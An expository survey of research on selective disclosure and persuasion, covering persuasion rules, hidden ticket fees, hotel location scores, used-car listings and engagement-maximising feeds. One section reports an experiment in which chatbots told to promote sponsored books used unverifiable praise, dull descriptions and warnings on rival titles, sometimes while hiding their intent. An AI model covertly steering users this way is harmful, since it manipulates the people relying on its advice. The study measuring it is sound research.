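Giving the sender some freedom to choose helps the receiver. With ten balls to choose from, a sender can usually find three As if the urn is red but not if it is yellow, so the display distinguishes the urns better than three random balls would. With fifty, almost any sender can find three As. A booking site that picks three facts out of several hundred is probably closer to the fifty-ball case.

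### Deciding in advance what will persuade

Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, ask how a listener should respond when a speaker leaves facts out. The speaker knows all the facts and wants her to say yes, but can present only a few of them, and must do so truthfully. She commits beforehand to a *persuasion rule*, which specifies the statements that will persuade her, and chooses it to make as few mistakes as possible. Nair and colleagues later used nearly the same game to model users and platforms. The main difference is that Glazer and Rubinstein's listener already knows how common each case is, while the user has to learn this from her past stays.

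One of their examples can be adapted to hotels. Suppose there are five attributes (balcony, sea view, garden, pool and sauna), and each hotel has each one independently with probability one half, so there are 32 equally common kinds of hotel. The user likes a hotel if it has at least three of the five, and the platform may show her two of these attributes.

| What the user accepts | Kinds of hotel she gets wrong, out of 32 |
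|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
| Any two attributes | 10 |
| Two attributes next to each other in the list above | 5 |
| Two of balcony, sea view and garden, or both pool and sauna | 4 |

If any two attributes persuade her, she wrongly accepts all ten kinds of hotel that have exactly two. The last rule divides the attributes into an outdoor group of three and a bathing group of two, and requires two from the same group. A hotel with three or more attributes always has such a pair, so she accepts every good hotel. She wrongly accepts only the four kinds that have exactly two attributes, both from the same group.

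She likes all five attributes equally, yet she accepts a hotel shown with a balcony and a sea view and declines one shown with a balcony and a pool. If the second hotel had any third attribute, it would have had a matching pair, and the platform would have shown that pair instead. She therefore infers that the second hotel has only a balcony and a pool.

No rule makes fewer than four mistakes. If a hotel has exactly three attributes, any pair the platform shows for it could also come from a hotel that has only that pair. The user must therefore either decline the good hotel or accept at least one bad one. There are ten kinds of hotel with exactly three attributes, and accepting one kind of bad hotel resolves this problem for at most three of them. Three mistakes therefore cover at most nine of the ten kinds.

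The bundle-learning algorithm of Nair and colleagues would do badly here because, with a complete record, it would discard all ten pairs and the user would decline everything.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that she can't get below four mistakes by randomising, for instance by accepting certain pairs only half the time. Consider the hotels for which the platform would show those pairs. If at least half of them are good, she does no worse by always accepting the pairs. If fewer than half are good, she does better by never accepting them.

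Randomness did help the listener in their earlier paper, *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004). There the speaker could make any claim, true or false, about two aspects of the case, and the listener could check only one. The speaker didn't know which one she would check, and so had a reason to be honest about both. This benefit doesn't arise when a platform can show only true attributes, because the user has no false claims to catch.

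### Can the user keep to her rule?

A rule helps the user only if the platform expects her to follow it, but she is free to abandon it once she sees a listing. Glazer and Rubinstein partly resolve this problem by proving that when the number of possible cases is finite and the listener can only accept or reject, every optimal rule can also be optimal after the fact. That is, the speaker can choose among equally persuasive statements in a way that leaves the listener with no reason to abandon her rule.

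In the five-attribute example, the user never has a reason to change how she responds to what the platform shows. If she sees a balcony and a sea view, she wants to accept, because at least two-thirds of the hotels for which the platform would show that pair are good. If she sees a balcony and a pool, she wants to decline, because she knows the hotel has none of the other attributes.

Other cases depend on how speakers choose between claims that serve them equally well. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a television producer looking for a guest with strong views. Among the candidates, 20% are hawks, 20% are doves, 30% are pretenders who can pass for either, and 30% know nothing and must stay silent. The producer's best rule is to invite anyone who expresses a view. But if all the pretenders pose as doves, only 40% of apparent doves are genuine, and the producer would rather turn them away. The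 producer is willing to follow the rule if the pretenders split evenly between the two poses, because then 57% of apparent hawks and 57% of apparent doves are genuine.

If a user always follows her rule, the platform has no particular reason to break ties in the way that keeps her following it. The theorem also covers only optimal rules, and a user with a short record may not have found one.

The theorem can also fail when the user has more than two options. Suppose 40% of hotels are worth a week's stay and 60% are worth only one night, and the platform always prefers a longer booking. Proof of a hotel's type exists only for the one-night hotels. The user could threaten to book nothing unless she sees that proof, and the platform would then show it for every one-night hotel. But when the proof is missing, she knows the hotel is worth a week, so she no longer wants to carry out her threat.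 This example is adapted from Glazer and Rubinstein's own counterexample. Someone comparing ten hotels for one weekend also has more than two options, so she can't rely on the theorem either.

### When the platform commits first

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the side that wants to persuade moves first. In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, the judge wants to reach the correct verdict, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation, for example by choosing which forensic tests to order, and must report the full result, whatever it is.

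The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict 30% of defendants with a perfect one. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent, which is 30 guilty and 30 innocent people out of 100 defendants. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as not, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the conviction rate is 60%. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation but gains nothing from it, because 70 of the 100 verdicts are right, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone.

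Who commits first matters as much for hotels. Half of the hotels in the five-attribute example are good. If the platform could commit first, it could promise to show no attributes, and a user who accepts when indifferent would accept every hotel and be right about half of them. If the user commits first to her best rule, she accepts 62.5% of hotels and is right about 87.5% of all hotels.

Platforms may struggle to make the kind of commitment the prosecutor relies on. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can run more in private and disclose only some of the results. The sender does worse than with full commitment if the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many more experiments the sender can run and the sender would benefit from disclosing results selectively. A booking site that awards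 a badge by a fixed standard but freely chooses everything else in the listing might face similar distrust.

### Rules that remove the reason to hide

*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* considers a college that, like the user, moves first. The college can choose a rule under which applicants gain nothing by hiding a test score. Krishnaswamy and colleagues note that hiding is a problem only because some applicants lack a score for innocent reasons. If everyone had taken both tests, the college could reject anyone who reported only one.

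One of their methods adapts *logistic regression*, a standard technique that multiplies each feature by a weight and turns the total into a probability. They record every feature as a positive number and allow only positive weights. Reporting another score can then raise an applicant's total but never lower it, so applicants report everything. The drawback is that the college can no longer treat a bad score as worse than a missing one.

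A user who wants to penalise street noise runs into the same restriction, but she can reward proof of quiet instead.

### Demanding a certified absence

Glazer and Rubinstein point out that a speaker who can prove a claim when it is true may be unable to disprove it when it is false. A platform can show "street noise" for a noisy hotel, but leaving those words out does not prove that a hotel is quiet. A reliable certificate of "no road noise" does, and a user can include that certificate in a bundle.

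In the earlier example with hotels A to E, hotel E had everything hotel A had, plus street noise, so no choice rule could accept A and decline E. Now suppose A, B, C and D all have the certificate. The user can insist on a balcony, a sea view and the certificate. Only A and B can show all three, so the user makes the right choice on all five hotels.

She needs a listing with three slots to do this. Two attributes are not enough, because E has the balcony and sea view, C has the balcony and certificate, and D has the sea view and certificate. She may need another slot for each further defect she wants to rule out.

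The certificate also has to be cheap and widely available. If inspectors visit only large hotels, a user who insists on a certificate will reject small hotels that are quiet.

Grossman suggests that a warranty can reveal quality when nobody can certify it in advance. A car buyer can't easily judge how well a manufacturer built a car, but can tell when it breaks down. A hotel could similarly promise a refund to any guest kept awake by traffic, which would cost a noisy hotel far more than a quiet one. Grossman's result assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality. Refunds for noise would fit that assumption less well, since some guests would complain about a quiet room to get their money back.

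### How sceptical people are in practice

People tend to underestimate how unfavourable withheld information is. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling in a laboratory game between senders and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least without repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would react, and those who withheld more did so in line with their predictions.

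Farina and colleagues found the same problem in a newer experiment and compared it with the effect of selection. Senders who could have shown every ball they had showed only about two-thirds of them. Receivers who saw no balls overestimated the chance of a red urn by 10 percentage points when the sender had one ball and by 15 when the sender had three. Receivers made errors of similar size when senders filled the display with balls picked from a larger set. But selection did more damage overall, because senders with many balls to choose from almost always selected, while receivers in the other games saw an empty display only some of the time.

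When senders showed up to three balls out of fifty, the correlation between receivers' guesses and the urn's true colour was 0.15. A receiver who made the best use of what senders showed would have reached 0.39. These results come from the last fifteen of thirty rounds, so receivers still fell short after many rounds of feedback.

Drawing inferences from what is left out seems harder when an item has several attributes, as a hotel listing does. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment on this kind of disclosure. Senders expected receivers to become more suspicious of the attributes left out, especially when senders disclosed only one, but receivers did not become more suspicious. A guest making the same mistake would not wonder why the platform chose to mention only a hotel's pool.

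Receivers can benefit from evidence even when the sender selects it. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) ran games based on Glazer and Rubinstein's two models, in which a sender made two claims and the receiver could verify only one. Receivers did better with this evidence than without it, and earned about as much when the sender chose the claim to verify as when they chose it themselves.

A user who insists on "no road noise" avoids the hardest part of the reasoning, which is estimating how likely noise is when a listing doesn't mention it. She only has to notice that the certificate is missing. The receivers in Farina and colleagues' experiment had to state a probability, so we can't infer from their mistakes how well people would follow a rule like hers.

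## What experiments on real buyers show

Buyers can work out some missing details much more easily than a hotel guest can guess the noise from a street the listing doesn't mention. StubHub, an American resale site for concert and sports tickets, charges buyers a fee of about 15%. If a listing leaves out the fee, a buyer who knows the site can just add 15% to the listed price. In 2015, the company tested whether hiding the fee would change what several million visitors bought.

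### Fees shown at once or at checkout

*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) describes a test by StubHub, which had included all fees in the first price users saw since January 2014. For ten days in August 2015, it showed a random half of its American visitors only the sellers' prices until checkout, where it added the fees. The other half saw the full price throughout. The table compares the two groups.

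| Outcome | Change when the fee appeared only at checkout |
|---|---|
| Spending per visitor | +20.6% |
| Visitors who bought at least once | +14.1% |
| Seats bought per visitor | +11.4% |
| Spending per buyer | +5.4% |
| Average price per seat | +5.7% |

Two faults in the random assignment put too many people in the hidden-fee group. Blake and colleagues left out the affected users, about a third of the site's traffic, and found that including them made little difference to the main results.

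Hiding the fee led people to buy better seats as well as more of them. A percentage fee adds more dollars to an expensive ticket than to a cheap one, so leaving it out makes the price difference between them look smaller. Buyers who saw the fee late were more likely to choose rows A to D, which are usually nearest the stage.

Better seats account for at least 28% of the extra revenue. This is a minimum because the hidden fee also drew in people who would otherwise have bought nothing. They probably chose cheaper tickets, which would lower the average price and hide some of the upgrading by other buyers. If these extra buyers had paid nothing, the others would have had to spend about 20% more each, so upgrading raised the others' spending by between 5% and 20%.

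Click records show that 28.0% of visitors who saw prices without fees opened a ticket from the event's listing page, compared with 23.6% of those who saw full prices. Of those who reached checkout, 18.5% of the first group completed the purchase, compared with 33.4% of the second. Many people balked at the fee, but so many more had reached checkout that StubHub still sold more tickets.

Fewer than a quarter of the users who first saw the fee at checkout went back to look for something cheaper. These users as a whole were twice as likely as the other group to look at three or more tickets. Some seem to have clicked through to checkout again to find the total for another ticket, though they could have worked it out from the fee they had already seen.

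Hidden charges do not always raise sales. Blake and colleagues discuss an experiment by Dertwinkel-Kalt, Köster and Sutter (2019) with more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema, which revealed its surcharge for 3D films only at checkout. More customers began a purchase, but more also gave up when they saw the total, and the two effects cancelled out.

### Experienced buyers, and what sellers did

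Experience protected StubHub's buyers only a little from the effect of hidden fees. Hiding the fee raised spending by 21.5% among people with no recorded earlier visits and by 15.1% among those with at least ten. The second estimate is imprecise because this group made up only 6% of the sample. Frequent visitors may also differ from newcomers in ways other than experience, such as income.

A better test of learning came after the ten-day experiment, when StubHub began showing all buyers the fee only at checkout. Some buyers had already encountered this during the experiment, while others were seeing it for the first time. If the first group had learned to allow for the fee, they should have spent less than the second. The two groups spent about the same over the next three months.

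The hidden fee did not drive buyers away either. People who bought during the experiment were slightly more likely to return within a year if they had been in the hidden-fee group. Among users who had logged in before the experiment, the two groups returned at almost the same rate. Competition may have pushed the company towards hiding fees. Ferguson of the US Federal Trade Commission wrote in a statement that upfront pricing had put StubHub at such a competitive disadvantage that the company soon gave it up.

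Sellers adapted too. After the switch to showing fees late, they listed relatively more seats in the front rows, and the share of tickets with round asking prices rose by about five percentage points. A round asking price is only useful if buyers see it before the fee is added. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on buyers because it compares listings before and after the switch, when the events on sale were also changing. For example, the American football season began that September.

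StubHub had run a smaller test in 2012, when it normally showed fees late in the purchase. It randomly picked 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches and showed their full prices from the start. People were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for those matches (p = 0.076), and buyers chose seats lower in the range of prices on offer. These results point in the same direction as those of the 2015 test. Assigning whole matches avoids a weakness of that test, in which someone with a phone and a laptop could land in both groups. Its own weakness is that buyers could switch from a match that looked expensive to one that looked cheap.

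### How much worse off were the ticket buyers?

The extra spending does not measure harm, because buyers got something for it. An invented example shows how much the spending and the harm can differ. A buyer is choosing between two seats, and the fee is 15%.

| Seat | Worth to her | Price without fee | Price with fee | Gain if there were no fee | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row K | $130 | $87 | $100 | $43 | $30 |
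| Row D | $144 | $100 | $115 | $44 | $29 |

If she sees full prices, she takes row K. If she sees prices without fees and ignores the fee entirely, she takes row D and spends $15 more for a seat worth $14 more to her, which leaves her $1 worse off. If overlooking the fee is her only mistake, an upgrade can't leave her worse off by more than the difference between the two fees, which is $2 here.

People who would otherwise have bought nothing can lose more. Someone who values the row D seat at $101 and pays $115 is $14 worse off than if she had stayed at home. Her loss can't exceed the fee if the seat was worth its listed price to her.

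These limits leave out the time buyers spent going back and forth to find ticket prices. They also rest on the assumption that buyers' choices best reflect what they want when they see full prices from the start. That seems reasonable, though everyone did see the total before paying, and some may have decided that the ticket was worth it after all. Blake and colleagues don't estimate buyers' welfare in dollars. They point out that higher profits could attract more sellers, whose competition might help buyers.

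The experiment therefore shows that hiding an unfavourable fact changes what people buy, even when the fact is simple and nearly the same for every item. It measures StubHub's gain precisely but provides almost no measure of the buyers' loss.

### What a missing location costs hotel guests

Abaluck, Compiani and Zhang (2026), in *A Method to Estimate Discrete Choice Models that is Robust to Consumer Search*, estimate a loss in dollars using 2012 and 2013 records of 54,648 users of the travel site Expedia. Expedia's search results showed each hotel's price, star rating and review score, but not how good its location was. Users had to open the hotel's page or find its pin on a map to judge that. Expedia had a location score for every hotel but didn't display it.

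It is hard to tell users who don't care about a hotel's location from users who don't know it. Both will book badly placed hotels, so a researcher who analyses bookings in the standard way will conclude that location matters little to both groups. Abaluck and colleagues address this by assuming that people open hotel pages in order of how promising the hotels look in the search results.

A user who has opened the hotel with the best location will always choose the hotel that suits her best, even if she has not opened all of them. Any hotel that would suit her better than the best-located one has a worse location, so it must be better on the attributes she can see before opening it. It therefore looked more promising in the search results, and she has opened it too. Only users who have opened the best-located hotel make a choice that depends on how good its location is.

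Let s₁ be the share of users who choose the best-located hotel, z a hotel's location and x an attribute that everyone can see, such as its star rating. The value of location relative to stars is

(∂²s₁ / ∂z₁∂zⱼ) ÷ (∂²s₁ / ∂z₁∂xⱼ)

where j is any other hotel. Differentiating by z₁ picks out the users who have opened the best-located hotel. The ratio then compares how they respond when a rival's location improves with how they respond when its star rating does. The standard method divides ∂s/∂z by ∂s/∂x for all users together, and so comes out too low when many of them haven't seen z.

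Abaluck and colleagues first tested the method in a laboratory, where people chose e-books with discounts that took effort to uncover. A dollar of discount should affect choices as much as a dollar off the price, so the ratio of the two effects should be 1. When the discounts were visible, the ratio was 1.09. When they were hidden, the standard method estimated it at 0.67 and the new method at 1.19, which is much closer to the ratio for visible discounts.

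Participants who could see the discounts received $0.64 more in discounts per choice but were only about $0.18 better off, because they passed up some books they liked more to get the bigger discounts. As with the theatre seats, the change in money was several times the change in welfare.

The method identified location as the only one of the four tested attributes that Expedia users were not seeing. Abaluck and colleagues calculate that showing everyone the location score would be worth $2.20 per choice, or 1.6% of the average price paid. Users would book slightly better-located hotels and pay slightly less for them, which suggests that Expedia gained from leaving out the score.

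The $2.20 figure is a prediction, because Expedia didn't change its page to test it. It leaves out the time users would save by not consulting the map, so the full benefit could be larger. But the main method assumes everyone values location in the same way, and the score is higher for hotels that are central and close to amenities. A guest visiting relatives in a distant suburb would gain little from seeing the score. The figure is also an average over all users, including many who would have booked the same hotel anyway.

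### Which facts should a used-car listing show?

Expedia could have helped its users by adding a fact to its search results, but when a page is full, a site can add one fact only by removing another. *Guiding Consumers through Lemons and Peaches* (Gardete and Antill, 2020) studies the choice of which facts to show at Shift, an online seller of used cars. It begins with an invented example of how the seller's and buyer's interests can conflict.

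There are four equally common cars, and each car's value is the sum of the values of its two characteristics. A shopper considers one of them and can either buy it or keep her present transport, which is worth 15 to her.

| Car | First characteristic | Second characteristic | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +20 | −10 | +10 |
| B | +20 | +10 | +30 |
| C | −20 | −10 | −30 |
| D | −20 | +10 | −10 |

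If the seller shows both characteristics, the shopper buys only B. If it shows only the first, A and B look identical, with an average value of 20, so she is willing to buy either. Checking the second characteristic before deciding would let her avoid A and raise her average result from 20 to 22.5, so she will do it only if she values avoiding the effort at less than 2.5.

Suppose it costs more. The results then depend on what the seller shows:

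| What the listing shows | Cars the shopper will buy | Her average result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 15 |
| First characteristic | A and B | 17.5 |
| Both characteristics | B | 18.75 |

The seller does best by showing one characteristic and leaving shoppers to look up the other. Shoppers would rather see both, but they are still better off with the seller's preferred listing than with no information.

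To see how strong this conflict is in practice, Gardete and Antill analysed the clicks of 12,887 people who browsed Shift's saloon cars in 2016. The main page showed each car's price, mileage and age. Shoppers had to click again for the inspection report, more photographs, or the vehicle history, which gives the number of accidents and previous owners. They used the clicks and test-drive requests to estimate how much shoppers valued each fact and how much effort it took to find. They then calculated what would happen if Shift swapped facts on the main page with facts that took another click to see.

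The swaps changed consumer welfare by between −0.4% and +2.5%, and the number of test drives by between −1.9% and +11.3%. Almost all the changes that helped shoppers also helped the seller. The best swap for both put the vehicle history on the main page and moved the price to the second level. Previous ownership accounted for more of the difference in value between cars than any other recorded fact, and price accounted for the least. Shoppers do care about price, but differences in price were comparatively little help in judging which car was the better buy.

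Gardete and Antill suspect that strong competition among online car sellers aligned the seller's interests with those of buyers, but they can't test this with data from one seller. The figures for the seller are also based on test drives rather than sales, on the assumption that the same share of test drives would lead to a purchase under every layout.

*Multiattribute Search*, the journal version by Gardete and Hunter (2024), also concludes that the seller's incentives tend to match those of consumers, but its analysis is considerably different. According to its online appendix, it used a sample of 2,659 consumers and assumed that what people learn from the photographs is unrelated to a car's other characteristics, whereas the 2020 version had estimated that relationship. The percentages above come from the 2020 model. Both versions found that interests mostly agree, which makes that finding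 more dependable than any of the individual numbers.

### A chatbot that recommends sponsored books

StubHub, Expedia and Shift all decided where to put facts. A chatbot can also vary how it describes each item and adapt the description to the person it is talking to. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how far this can steer buyers. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. A fifth of the books each reader saw were randomly chosen to be "sponsored".

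Some readers used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books first. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other versions, Salvi and colleagues told the model to persuade readers to choose the sponsored books. In one of these, they also added "Sponsored" labels and warned readers in advance, and in another they told the model to hide its intentions.

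| How readers chose | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first barely raised that share, and switching from a search page to a neutral chatbot made no clear difference. A chatbot that tried to persuade readers raised the share by 34 percentage points over the neutral chatbot, so at least a third of readers chose a different book because the model tried to influence them. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models.

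The models promoted sponsored books mostly without making false claims. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average than those of other books, and much more likely to use superlatives and to connect the book with the reader's tastes. Claims that contradicted the catalogue were only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books, while claims that couldn't be checked against it, such as vague praise from critics, were 43 points more common.

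The models often added warnings to the unsponsored books or described them in a few flat words. These two habits were more strongly associated with readers choosing a sponsored book than any form of praise was. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this correlation doesn't show that the habits caused the choices. It fits the earlier point that a platform can send a user to the wrong item by underselling the right one.

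### Why labels did so little

With labels and a warning, the share of readers who chose sponsored books fell from 61.2% to 55.5%. The difference is not statistically significant, but the margins of error are wide enough to allow for a fall of about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues also tested the two versions in separate studies a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable than one within a single study. It is more certain that over half of readers chose a sponsored book even when they knew the chatbot was promoting some titles and could see which ones.

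The detection score is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were sponsored. Readers who noticed no bias score zero. Without labels, only 22.3% of readers noticed that the persuading chatbot was biased. Those who did identified the books it favoured with an average accuracy of 80%.

A score of 35.1% seems low for readers who could see the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but did not connect them to the chatbot's advice. A label shows that a book is sponsored, but not that the dull description of the book beside it is part of the promotion.

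### Did readers regret their choices?

To find out whether readers valued the books they had chosen, Salvi and colleagues offered each of them a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the study and which books were sponsored, and repeated the offer. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups that had used a persuading chatbot, by 3.2 points in the neutral chatbot group, and by a negligible 1.2 points in the search page group.

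Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots genuinely convinced readers, because readers offered a dollar in place of their book kept sponsored books as often as books they had found for themselves. The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Most readers in every group took the dollar, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, so their decisions reveal little about how well the books suited them.

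It also compares the book with a dollar, but the loss from steering is the difference in value between that book and the one the reader would otherwise have picked. She may keep a sponsored book she values at $2 without learning that the chatbot steered her away from one worth $6 to her. Such losses may have been small on average in this experiment, because the computer chose the sponsored books at random and they were no worse than the rest. But a real sponsor has the most reason to pay for promotion when its product would not sell as well without it.

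The drop after the second offer is also hard to interpret. About one in seven of the readers who had kept a book they were persuaded to choose gave it up. Some may have realised that the book didn't suit them, while others may have resented the manipulation. The drop was as large among readers who had seen labels and a warning from the start, so they had not already learned from the labels whatever they learned from the final explanation.

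Readers rated the chatbots more highly than the search page, but were no more confident that their book was a good fit and no more likely to expect to read it. A company that judged its chatbot by satisfaction scores would have seen an improvement, even though there was no sign that anyone had found a better book.

### Why the results differ

Each study measures harm differently, and each measure has a blind spot.

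| Study | Evidence on harm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| StubHub | Spending, compared with buyers who saw full prices | The value of the better seats, and time lost |
| Expedia | Estimated dollar gain from showing location | Differences in where guests want to stay |
| Used cars | Estimated change in consumer welfare | Mistaken beliefs about hidden facts |
| Sponsored books | Willingness to keep the book over a dollar | The book the reader would have picked otherwise |

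The findings differ most on prices. Hiding part of the price led StubHub's buyers to spend more, yet shoppers in the used-car model gain when the price moves off the main page. The main reason is that the model's shoppers know how prices, mileage and other facts go together across the seller's cars. If they can't see a price, they assume a realistic one, so hiding it can't systematically fool them. StubHub's buyers, by contrast, behaved as if the fee were lower than it was. Gardete and Antill found that shoppers plan ahead when deciding what to click on, but this doesn't show that their guesses about hidden facts are accurate. The model's layout also put something useful where the price had been, whereas StubHub's buyers got nothing in exchange.

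Shift also had to use one layout for all its cars, so it couldn't move accident histories off the main page only for cars that had been in accidents. In Nair and colleagues' model, by contrast, the platform chooses what to leave out separately for each item. The single layout probably explains much of why the interests of seller and shopper agreed.

The persuading chatbot had no such restriction, so it could praise one book, attach a warning to the next and change its approach for each reader. A StubHub buyer can correct for a hidden fee with one multiplication, and a car shopper can click to see the price. A reader who distrusts the chatbot can't make a similar correction, because she doesn't know how it would have described the unsponsored books if there had been no sponsored ones.

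## Why engagement can rise while users are worse off

So far, the user has known what she wanted, and the platform could harm her only by misleading her about an item. But she can also end up worse off when she knows exactly what she is getting. A guest who finishes a bowl of crisps at a party may wish the host had put it out of reach, and a host who refills it, thinking the guest wants more, will make matters worse. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to introduce a model of a platform that sincerely wants its users to be happy but can observe only what they do.

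### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as having an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". She watches a stream of items, such as short videos. If a video appeals to system 1, she goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, allowing for the risk that system 1 will keep her there. They treat system 2's preferences as her real ones, so user welfare here means system 2's utility.

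Four numbers describe the situation:

- v̄ is the average value of a video to system 2 while it still wants to watch.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in that time.
- q, the *span*, is the chance after each video that system 2 wants another.
- p, the *moreishness*, is the chance that a video hooks system 1.

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 wants to be there. This lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and she gains v̄ − W from each. In the second, system 2 has had enough, but she can't leave until a video fails to hook system 1. This adds p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each costs her W. Therefore

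Expected utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, she doesn't open the app, and both figures are zero. The table shows the results for v̄ = 3 and W = 1.

| Span (q) | Moreishness (p) | Videos per session | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
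| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the first five rows, the platform makes its videos more and more moreish. Sessions grow to three times their original length while the user's utility falls to zero, and then she quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement peaks at the point where the user gains nothing from her visits. Real users differ in what else they could do with their time, so they would leave gradually rather than all at once.

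The third and last rows both have sessions of five videos, but her utility is 1 in one and 10 in the other. The platform can't distinguish these cases using session length alone, or using a thumbnail metric that counts prolonged watching as satisfaction. The number of people who open the app is a better clue. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content is probably moreish.

### When engagement is a good guide

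Videos that are slightly more moreish can also be ones that system 2 enjoys more. Suppose v̄ rises from 3 to 3 + p as the videos become more moreish, and q stays at 0.5. The user's utility is then highest when p is about 0.29, so up to that point the platform helps her by seeking longer sessions. But engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.85, where her utility is back to zero.

Engagement can also mislead a platform when nothing hooks the user. A good tutorial might give her what she came for in two videos worth 3 each, for a utility of 4. A padded version might take ten videos worth 1.2 each, for a utility of 2. She watches five times as many videos of the padded version because it takes longer to give her what she wanted.

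Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for a user than the best available, it must be more moreish, or have a longer span and a lower value. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, a platform that maximises engagement will also come close to maximising the user's utility.

The effects are harder to predict when the platform offers a choice of thumbnails. A longer menu gives system 2 better options, but each extra thumbnail is another chance to attract system 1. A platform that maximises engagement usually offers too many thumbnails, but Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which it offers too few.

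In their example, the user wants one video and her time is worth 1. Each video is worth either 1.011 or 1.05 to her, with equal probability, and each thumbnail has a 1% chance of hooking her. If the page offers one video, she always watches it, because even the poorer kind is worth slightly more than her time and the risk of being hooked. If it offers two, that risk roughly doubles and the poorer kind is no longer worth it, so she leaves about a quarter of the time. By their formulas, her average viewing falls from 1.01 videos to 0.77, while her utility rises from 0.0204 to 0.0220 because she usually finds the better kind. The platform would therefore show her one video, though she would be better off with two. The differences are tiny, but the example shows that maximising engagement doesn't always mean offering users more choice than is good for them.

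This argument assumes that a user's system 2 preferences reflect what is good for her. Someone who meant to read a novel but watched silly videos instead may have had a better evening as a result. However, Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and some of them happier, which suggests that much of the time people spend there is worth little to them.

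### Creators who combine quality with tricks

A platform that ranks by engagement also changes what people make for it. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model creators who compete for recommendations. Each makes one post and chooses how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks, such as a clickbait headline or a deliberately offensive tone. Both raise engagement, and tricks do so with less effort, but users like quality and dislike tricks. The platform recommends the most engaging post that would not make the user leave.

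Suppose tricks take no effort to add, and a post gives the user a utility of 1 + quality − tricks. If the platform recommends posts at random, creators gain nothing by adding quality or tricks, so she gets plain posts worth 1. If it ranks posts by engagement, a creator who adds no quality can add up to one unit of tricks without driving her away. A rival who adds one unit of quality can add two units of tricks, and wins the recommendation. Competition raises quality, but the extra tricks cancel the benefit, so her utility is zero with either post.

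Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users are alike and would benefit from a plain post, engagement ranking leaves them worse off than random recommendations, even when tricks take effort to produce. If users get no benefit from a plain post, they gain nothing overall under either system.

Engagement ranking can leave users better off than random recommendations when some users tolerate tricks better than others. A post that less tolerant users find barely bearable still gives more tolerant users some benefit, and competition may have made it better than the posts in a random feed. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two kinds of user in which engagement ranking beats random recommendations. They also construct cases in which it does worse, but these require the two groups to differ enough in tolerance. Engagement ranking probably does worse there because creators aim at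 one group or the other, and tolerant users get posts with as many tricks as they will put up with.

In the model, if users are alike, making tricks harder lowers the average quality of what they see, because creators still need tricks to compete and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues infer that publishing a ranking algorithm, which makes it easier to game, could improve quality. But that needn't make users better off. In the example above, tricks take no effort and the user's utility is zero. Engagement ranking can also produce less engagement than ranking by quality. This can happen when users vary widely in their tolerance, because each creator can then hope to win only a small share of them and so puts in little effort.

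These users know what a post is worth to them before they read it, so reading it never leaves them worse off. A user who believes a clickbait headline could end up worse off for reading the post.

Immorlica and colleagues also looked for the predicted link between quality and tricks in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who had rated tweets in their feeds by how angry the writer seemed. Angrier tweets had slightly more "favourites", with a correlation of 0.13 in the feed ranked by engagement and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support, because the correlations are small and the test uses favourites to measure quality. Favourites are a form of engagement, so the same pattern would appear if anger simply attracted clicks.

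### Learners that profit from changing their users

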